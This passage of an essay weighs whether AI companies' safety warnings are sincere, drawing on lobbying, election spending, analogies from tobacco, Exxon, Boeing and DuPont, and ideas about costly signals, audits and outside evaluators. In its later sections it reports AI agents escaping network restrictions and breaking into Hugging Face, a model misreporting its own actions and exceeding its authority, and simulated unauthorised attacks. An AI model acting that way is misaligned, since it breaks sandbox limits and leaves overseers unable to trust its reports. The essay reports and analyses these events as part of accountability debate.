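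The blocking power would cost Anthropic far more than SB 53, since officials could stop the company from selling its most valuable product. But Anthropic wrote the proposal itself, and the proposal can't show how far the company would go to defend that power once legislators start making amendments. Some competitors object that stricter rules would slow American companies and help China, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

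### Election money

AI companies and their executives also spent money to influence which legislators were elected. Much of it went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates for Congress.

The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants a single, light set of national rules. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, its main donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ($50 million) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million). Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports how the two groups did in the November midterms.

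| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Citation Needed counts only $37.3 million that Leading the Future spent for or against particular candidates. The win rates are weak evidence of what voters want, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It also planned advertisements about the economy and immigration rather than AI (Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026)).

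The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Public First did better in November, when Wiener won a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

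Brockman's money thus helped defeat the candidate who wrote a law that OpenAI says it supported. Brockman called the gift personal and said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs and that no outside group speaks for it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objected that the statement left out Lehane's role in setting up the network. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in June he had no plans to give more, and that a promised second $25 million never arrived.

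Anthropic wasn't fully open about its political money either. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. News outlets assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic had forbidden this for federal elections but didn't say so publicly until a reporter asked. The confusion probably helped Public First by making it look like a stronger opponent, according to Transformer.

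When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift in July, it said neither gift could go toward electing candidates. The gifts may still have supported election spending indirectly. Such nonprofits usually keep election spending below half of their total, so $40 million spent on public education could let the group spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

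Meta announced plans to spend $65 million on state contests. Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as both AI networks combined. About half of it supported Republicans in Texas, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Musk has so many other interests that his spending is poor evidence of his views on AI rules.

### Who passes

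| Company | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testified for Illinois's audits; wants a power to block releases | Asked for weaker enforcement in SB 1047 | Passes |
| OpenAI | Testified for Illinois's audits; backs parts of the FRONTIER Act | Opposed SB 1047; supported the liability bill | Passes since 2026 |
| Google | Signed the EU's voluntary code | Opposed SB 1047; lobbied for the ten-year ban | No evidence of a pass |
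| Meta | – | Opposed SB 1047; lobbied for the ten-year ban | Test doesn't apply |
| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 | Signed only part of the EU code | Passed in 2024, unclear since |

Meta's lobbying matches what Zuckerberg says, because he doesn't warn of catastrophe. Google's case is more awkward because Hassabis signed the extinction statement, while the people who run the company's lobbying have worked against the best-known American bill on catastrophic risk. Hassabis has never run that lobbying himself.

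xAI also sued over a Colorado law on AI developers, with the federal government on its side, and the state repealed the law before it took effect. That law concerned discrimination by algorithms, so someone who fears extinction could consistently oppose it.

OpenAI testified for SB 315 before the Hugging Face break-in, so embarrassment over that incident can't explain why it changed its position. But the judgment that OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying matches their warnings rests mainly on the Illinois audits, which don't start until 2028. An auditor can report that a company has broken its own safety rules, but this burdens the company much less than a government power to stop a launch would.

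## What happened when leaders in other industries faced this choice?

Outsiders can follow what AI companies' leaders say publicly and what their lobbyists ask for, but they rarely learn what staff tell those leaders in private. In several older industries, courts, investigators and journalists have obtained internal documents, so we can compare what companies knew with what they said publicly.

### Cigarettes and the united front

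In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette makers met to plan a response to growing fears about smoking. They agreed that no company would try to win customers by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than anyone else's. On 4 January 1954 the industry published a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". In it, the companies called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and said they believed their products were not injurious. By then the companies had documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief that summarises the findings of a later trial.

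The industry held this position for more than 40 years. In a 1971 television interview, Philip Morris's president, Joseph Cullman, denied that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009) recounts that his vice-president for research had given him contrary information two years earlier.

Seven tobacco chief executives testified under oath to a House subcommittee in April 1994. William Campbell of Philip Morris USA said, "I believe nicotine is not addictive," and the other six said the same (Time's *Scandal*). Campbell also compared cigarettes to coffee and pointed out that more than 40 million Americans had quit (transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*). The executives agreed to hand over their companies' animal research only after several members pressed them, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported the next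 day. Philip Morris openly accepted that smoking is addictive in October 1999. Prosecutors never charged any of the seven with perjury. It is hard to prove that someone lied about what he believes, especially when people define addiction differently.

The government did win a civil case. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had run a racketeering scheme to deceive the public for more than 50 years. She called it "absurd" to suppose that such senior people didn't know their statements were false. The appeals court largely upheld her judgment and agreed that she could infer what the executives knew from decades of company research that consistently supported the same conclusion. She also had unusually frank documents, including one in which an official at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, wrote that someone might find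 "we are making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

The penalties were slow and limited. An appeals court had already ruled that the government could not use this law to take the companies' past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, but their appeals delayed these until 2017, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. That was 63 years after the Frank Statement. The companies agreed to pay far more, about $206 billion over 25 years, in a separate 1998 settlement with 46 states.

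The agreement of 1953 may matter more for AI than the denials do. If the companies had competed on safety, each would have had a reason to publicise the dangers of its rivals' cigarettes. The Tobacco Institute's executive committee understood this, and warned that if any company acted in its own interest, "obvious vulnerability would be the result". Liggett, a small company, did so in 1997, when it admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and it helped the states sue the others. Kessler imposed no orders on Liggett. Under Amodei's plan for pacing, rivals would agree on standards, which need not silence anyone. An agreement about what AI companies may say about one another's safety would be much more dangerous.

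### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at the oil company Exxon, briefed its top managers on how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could warm the planet. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested the accuracy of the company's forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Some came from the company's own models and others from outside research that its scientists had passed on. The researchers compared each projection with the warming recorded up to 2019.

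The researchers counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the actual warming by no more than the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63 per cent. Twelve passed once the researchers allowed for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases. When they treated all the scenarios on one graph as a single forecast, ten of 12 passed, or 83 per cent.

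| | ExxonMobil's 16 projections | 18 projections by academic and government scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Uncertainty | ±21 per cent | ±16 per cent |

A skill score of 100 per cent means a perfect forecast, and zero means a forecast no better than assuming the temperature would stay the same.

In public, ExxonMobil's chief executives questioned whether scientists could predict climate change. In 2000 Lee Raymond wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent". In 2015 Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. A confidential Exxon forecast from 1982 implied that the higher concentration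 would bring 1.3°C more warming.

Two of the three researchers have helped with lawsuits against the industry, but the documents are public and anyone can repeat the calculations. The study doesn't show that ExxonMobil had secret knowledge, since five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers and the company knew about as much as university scientists did. Its leaders misled people by contradicting that knowledge. They presented real uncertainty about how much the planet would warm as doubt about whether people were warming it at all, even though their own scientists' margin of error had excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming.

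Cities, counties and states have filed dozens of lawsuits over such statements. ExxonMobil won an early one in 2019, when a New York judge ruled that the state had not proved the company misled investors about the costs of climate rules. No court has issued a judgment against ExxonMobil comparable to Kessler's.

### The sentence Boeing left out

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Faulty sensor data had repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down. In November Boeing's safety review board decided that the problem was an "airplane safety issue" that the company had to fix, and engineers began to redesign the software. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, learned of the board's conclusion mid-month.

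Boeing's press office was drafting a statement at the same time, and some versions mentioned the redesign. Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022) reports that Boeing's shares had fallen by more than 11 per cent, and that Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was "playing defense". He suggested removing the passage about the redesign. The statement Boeing issued on 27 November didn't mention MCAS, but focused on possible mistakes by the pilots and the airline's mechanics, and assured passengers that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Boeing's shares rose 4.8 per cent after the statement was released.

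Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia 103 days later, killing 157 people, and investigators again found that MCAS had activated repeatedly. Muilenburg then told reporters and analysts that there had been "no surprise or gap" in how Boeing got the plane certified, although he knew of evidence that raised doubts about this.

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle charges of misleading investors. The SEC (2022) found that they had been negligent, which is less serious than intending to deceive, and they neither admitted nor denied the findings. Muilenburg had lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. Boeing also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator. Its directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement of a *Caremark* lawsuit over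 their oversight of safety.

In Boeing's defence, it had told pilots in November how to respond if the nose dropped unexpectedly, and both its engineers and the regulator thought the planes could keep flying during the redesign. Muilenburg may have believed this too. But Boeing had not told airlines and passengers about the redesign, so they could not judge for themselves whether to wait for it before flying.

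### One agency for promotion and safety

Governments have also given promotion and oversight to the same people, and in two American cases legislators later took one of the jobs away.

In 1954 Congress asked the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to make sure it was safe. Ten years later the commission had scientists update a 1957 estimate that the worst possible reactor accident would kill 3,400 people. Reactors had since become much larger, and the new calculations went as high as 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish them. It told Congress that the damage could be substantially greater than in the earlier study but gave no figures, and it released the papers only in 1973, after critics demanded them under the Freedom of Information Act.

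Officials had a respectable reason for caution, because the calculations assumed an extreme accident without estimating its likelihood. Much later studies put the probable death toll far lower. An AI company might give the same reason for not disclosing a worst case. But the commission could have published the number with those caveats. Hiding it gave people reason to doubt the officials' other safety claims. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts also revealed doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems.

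Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while another agency took over research and development. Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power backed the split. The supporters had come to think that the public would not trust safety rulings from an agency whose success depended on building reactors.

Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a legal duty to encourage civil aviation as well as regulate it. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, publicly vouched for the airline's safety. Yet three months earlier, an office within the FAA had recommended that the agency consider making ValuJet requalify for its licence. Five weeks after the crash, the FAA found serious deficiencies and ValuJet stopped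 flying. Peña asked Congress to make safety the agency's primary mission, and that October Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote flying.

The change was partly cosmetic. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend the FAA to change how it worked, and wanted to deal with any public perception of a conflict. The nuclear reform was also incomplete. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the new regulator.

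The FAA's duty to promote flying ended in 1996, but that didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes. While the agency was deciding how much training pilots needed, two Boeing employees told it that the plane's MCAS software would activate only in rare, high-speed conditions. Boeing later widened those conditions, and the employees didn't tell the FAA. One of them wrote that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", though a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. After the Lion Air crash in 2018, the FAA let the plane keep flying even though its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

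So a regulator needs to have its own access to the facts and to be free of any duty to promote the industry. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation doesn't fully meet either condition. It sees only the models that companies volunteer, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business.

### DuPont changes sides

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. For years it denied that the evidence justified phasing them out. It then gave them up, and people still argue about why.

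| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish their theory that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight |
| 1974 and 1975 | DuPont promises Congress, and then newspaper readers, that it will stop making CFCs if credible evidence shows that they threaten health |
| About 1980 | DuPont largely stops looking for substitutes and helps to found an industry group that opposes further rules |
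| May 1985 | British scientists report a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports international limits on CFCs |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which would halve production |
| 4 March 1988 | DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, tells three senators that the science does not call for dramatic cuts |
| 15 March 1988 | A panel led by NASA reports that ozone is also declining over the northern hemisphere, and blames CFCs |
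| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, which had become a cheap product with thin profits. Limits would create demand for more expensive substitutes, and DuPont had the money and the chemists to develop them before its competitors. A treaty would also bind foreign producers, which an American law would not.

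In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson disputes the popular story that DuPont changed sides because it had substitutes ready. The company had restarted its research on them only in 1986, and many uses of CFCs still had no replacement two years later.

Commercial advantage explains DuPont's support for a treaty in 1986 quite well, but not why Heckert defended CFCs on 4 March 1988 and gave them up 20 days later. The market can't have changed much in that time, but the evidence had, and one of DuPont's scientists, Mack McFarland, had worked on the NASA panel. DuPont probably acted when it did because of the science, and the prospect of selling substitutes made the decision much easier. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of the company's sales.

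DuPont's 1975 promise had some value, because the senators quoted it to Heckert and he had to answer them. But it was weak because DuPont never said what evidence would count as credible, so for 13 years the company itself decided whether it had to act. In November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it decided nobody could build AI safely. That promise has the same weakness, and keeping it would mean giving up almost all of Anthropic's business.

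### Where AI is different

Unlike Campbell and Raymond, who played down the dangers of what they sold, Amodei, Altman and Musk have publicly warned that AI might destroy the world. They may have done other things wrong, but they haven't copied the Frank Statement, so the cigarette companies that Amodei often mentions are a poor match for his own.

Boeing is a closer match, because its failure concerned one finding about one product. OpenAI made a similar omission in May 2026, when it praised a model's mathematics without mentioning that the model had hacked its way onto the internet. OpenAI had at least taken the model out of use, while Boeing's planes kept carrying passengers. Loud warnings about extinction don't make up for such an omission. They may even hide it, because listeners will assume that someone so frank about that risk would also have mentioned a hack.

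The science is also much less settled. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so a judge could not infer, as Kessler did, that a leader who dismisses the danger knows it is real. The inference would be fair only if the leader denied something specific, such as a failed test he had already read about.

These cases could also mislead us, because people remember them for dangers that turned out to be real. Biologists' 1974 call for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments is a counterexample. The US government imposed strict rules in 1976 but began to relax them within a few years, as the work proved safer than many had feared. James Watson, who had signed the call, later regretted it. But the harm was modest, as some research started late and a large biotechnology industry still developed. This offers some reassurance to an AI leader who worries about warning too much,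 though a long delay to AI could do more harm.

The worst harms from AI are still forecasts, but that alone doesn't excuse silence. Exxon's managers heard about global warming more than 20 years before the company's scientists expected anyone to detect it, and the Atomic Energy Commission withheld an estimate of an accident that had never happened. Supran and colleagues could check Exxon's forecasts against four decades of temperature records, but nobody can yet do that for a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe. The courts and regulators in these cases acted after the harm, nearly four years after Boeing's press release and 52 years after the Frank Statement, but if the leaders' worst fears about AI are right, there may be no one left to act afterwards.

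## What would make a leader's disclosure believable?

Amodei and Altman have both written that they would rather stop than build AI that nobody can control. A chief executive who didn't believe this could have written the same thing, because writing it requires almost no sacrifice. Outsiders need evidence that a liar would find hard to produce, such as a sacrifice too large to make for show or a claim that somebody else can check.

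### When a delay proves something

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly signal, an act that takes money or effort, can reveal what words can't. In his example, employers could learn about a worker's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able workers found it easier to finish than others did. A costly signal from an AI company would work the same way.

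Suppose delaying a new model by six weeks would make it safer but cost the company $2 billion. A sincere leader values the added safety at $3 billion, counting the harm it would spare other people, while an insincere leader values it at nothing. The sincere leader would see the delay as a net gain of $1 billion, and the insincere leader would see it as a loss of $2 billion. Only the sincere leader would delay, so anyone who sees the delay can tell that he is sincere.

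If the delay cost $4 billion, neither would accept it. A leader who refuses a very expensive delay may therefore still be sincere.

The signal also weakens if the delay brings the company benefits such as new customers, better recruits or a higher share price. Suppose half of all leaders are sincere, and the reward for delaying grows in proportion to the public's confidence that the leader is sincere.

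| Reward if the public fully trusts the leader | Who delays | Chance that a leader who delays is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Only sincere leaders | 100 per cent |
| $2.5 billion | All sincere leaders and a quarter of the insincere ones | 80 per cent |
| $5 billion | Everyone | 50 per cent, the same as before |

In the middle row, an insincere leader who copied the sincere ones would at first make a profit of $0.5 billion. But as more insincere leaders copy, the public trusts a delay less and the reward shrinks. When confidence falls to 80 per cent, the reward is $2 billion and copying is no longer profitable. In the last row, the reward is still $2.5 billion when everybody delays, so the public learns nothing from a delay.

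A delay is therefore the best evidence when it is expensive, earns little praise and has no other business purpose. Outsiders must also be able to see that it cost the company money.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and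 that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Much of Anthropic's other work continued, including smaller-scale research. It had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that "what sells this quarter arrived on schedule". But Anthropic postponed full internal use of one frontier model, and it paused the general release of new ones until its filters against misuse improve.

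Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the delay cost. The company took in about $17 billion in the third quarter. If the next model would raise revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would lose about $800 million in sales. The loss could be much larger if a rival used the time to take the lead, and Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

An insincere leader might have accepted some of that cost too. The weights are Anthropic's most valuable property, and even a company that cared nothing for the public would want to protect them from theft. Customers also prefer models that follow instructions. The announcement may have earned goodwill, but we can't measure it by the rise in Anthropic's shares that day, which had too many other causes.

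Even a sincere and expensive delay may add little safety. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he estimated that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. He pointed out that research continued during the pretraining delay.

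Lifland expects more from Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The wait applies to each new model, so its effects can add up.

| Measure, if companies keep it up as AI takes over AI research | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
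| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants Congress to require | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are also medians, and Lifland calls the figures for the longer wait highly uncertain.

Tech Trenches mainly objects that outsiders can't check any of this. They never saw the original November date and won't see the training start in January. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and hasn't promised to publish a record of how it uses each new model.

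The best evidence that the delay happened is the prospectus, which mentioned it five weeks before Amodei's essay. Buyers of the shares could sue if that statement was materially false, so inventing the delay would have been dangerous. For this reason, the blog Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But according to the blog, the prospectus gave only one of Amodei's two reasons, protecting the weights from theft, and an insincere leader would have that reason too.

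### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions. It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not identify those evaluations.

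The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles without overstepping its limits. OpenAI therefore gave up a model that was in some ways more useful than the one it was selling.

The decision is moderate evidence of sincerity by the standard applied to Anthropic. OpenAI lost a flagship launch, but it kept working on the underlying model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its customers waited only about six weeks. An insincere leader could have made the same choice, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and a scandal after the launch might have hurt OpenAI more than the delay. The decision may also have earned some trust, less than two weeks after Altman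 told the Dreamforce audience that the world should trust his industry.

OpenAI's decision was easier to check in one respect, because anyone could see the model was not on sale. But outsiders could not see the test results or find out whether the launch would have been delayed anyway.

OpenAI had also interrupted its work for safety a few days earlier. On 20 September an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training and testing of its most capable models with outside tools until it had better precautions. A purely selfish company would also have had good reason to do that after the Hugging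 Face incident.

After the August slowdowns, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Examiners inside the company

Embedded evaluators could answer Tech Trenches' objection. With access to internal schedules and computing records, they could confirm when Anthropic had planned to start training and when it did start.

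Anthropic has given this access to six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. METR's staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

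Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing what Anthropic has written about chemical and biological weapons.

The companies choose their evaluators, and at first they wanted more control over what the evaluators could publish. In September Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

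Both companies reasonably worry that examiners could carry trade secrets to a rival, but outsiders often need those secrets to judge the danger. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing (Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made the report harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

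Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access and free use of their models (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It has also found weaknesses that the companies had missed. METR lists two such cases from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents.

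But METR can't do this work if the companies stop inviting it. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that they had drafted, edited and redacted the report knowing it might deter companies from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident.

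Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the paperwork.

### Testers the company can't choose

If the law gives a government tester access to a company's models, the tester doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint. A company would be unlikely to advertise that result. But government testing fixes the problem only if companies must submit their models, and the American centre still relies on companies to volunteer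 theirs.

Lifland thinks a government should also be able to block a dangerous model. Officials will have to make disputed judgments, but he trusts companies less to weigh the public's interest against their own. Amodei has asked for such a power since June. In October, though, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately promoting a draft bill to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have allowed a model to be halted only if the Commerce Department requested it, a federal judge agreed, and the risk was imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

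The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and incident reports. Anthropic soon said it would revise that part, and Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. But the draft would have given the government much less power than Amodei had requested in his essay. Companies could prevent such surprises by publishing any bill they give to legislators.

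An outside auditor has the narrower task of comparing a company's claims with its records. Audits like those Illinois will require would suit claims about whether something happened, such as the 14-day wait.

An audit is more believable when the company being audited doesn't hire the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories then polluted less. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign each company an auditor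 paid from it.

Even an honest auditor can only hold a company to the rules that apply to it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another for its own use. He fears companies could write risk reports that look thorough but commit them to nothing.

### Promises that a company can't rewrite

An AI company can avoid the weakness in DuPont's promise about CFCs by stating in advance which test result would make it stop and what it would do next.

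Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger with stricter safeguards at each level. It promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but it had not published a definition of the fourth level in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" (*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

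Anthropic can change the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy at any time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". OpenAI's proposal of 30 November to limit how far AI may exceed human ability is even vaguer, because it gives no number or timetable and names no one to enforce it.

A threshold also needs an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place before its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it judged that it had not reached that point. METR's November estimate puts the company almost exactly there, but the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and not all of it comes from AI. Anthropic could be well short of the threshold or already past it. Someone outside the company should decide which, using a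 method known to everyone in advance.

Finally, breaking the promise has to carry a penalty. A company could write its threshold into an agreement with a regulator, with a large fine for ignoring it. In the earlier example, a fine of more than $2 billion for skipping the delay would make even the insincere leader wait, so the public would no longer need to know whether he was sincere.

### Grading the companies

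The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, tries to put pressure on AI companies by grading them twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Seven researchers and governance experts used public information and the companies' survey answers to grade each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

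In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. No company earned an A in any category, and NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that all nine failed on existential safety. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

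The AI Safety Index's overall grade is a poor measure of candour, because only one of its six categories is directly about sharing information. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grade doesn't measure how safely a model behaves either. OpenAI led the risk assessment category in an edition published four days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

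Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey. Marking them down on openness is fair, but they may be doing safety work that the reviewers couldn't see. Mistral says the method doesn't suit companies that let people download their models. The institute also campaigns about extinction risk, so a company that thinks the danger is remote is unlikely to get a good grade for existential safety. The index is most useful for following one company over time, because readers can easily check whether a promise has disappeared between editions.

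### Giving the second job to someone else

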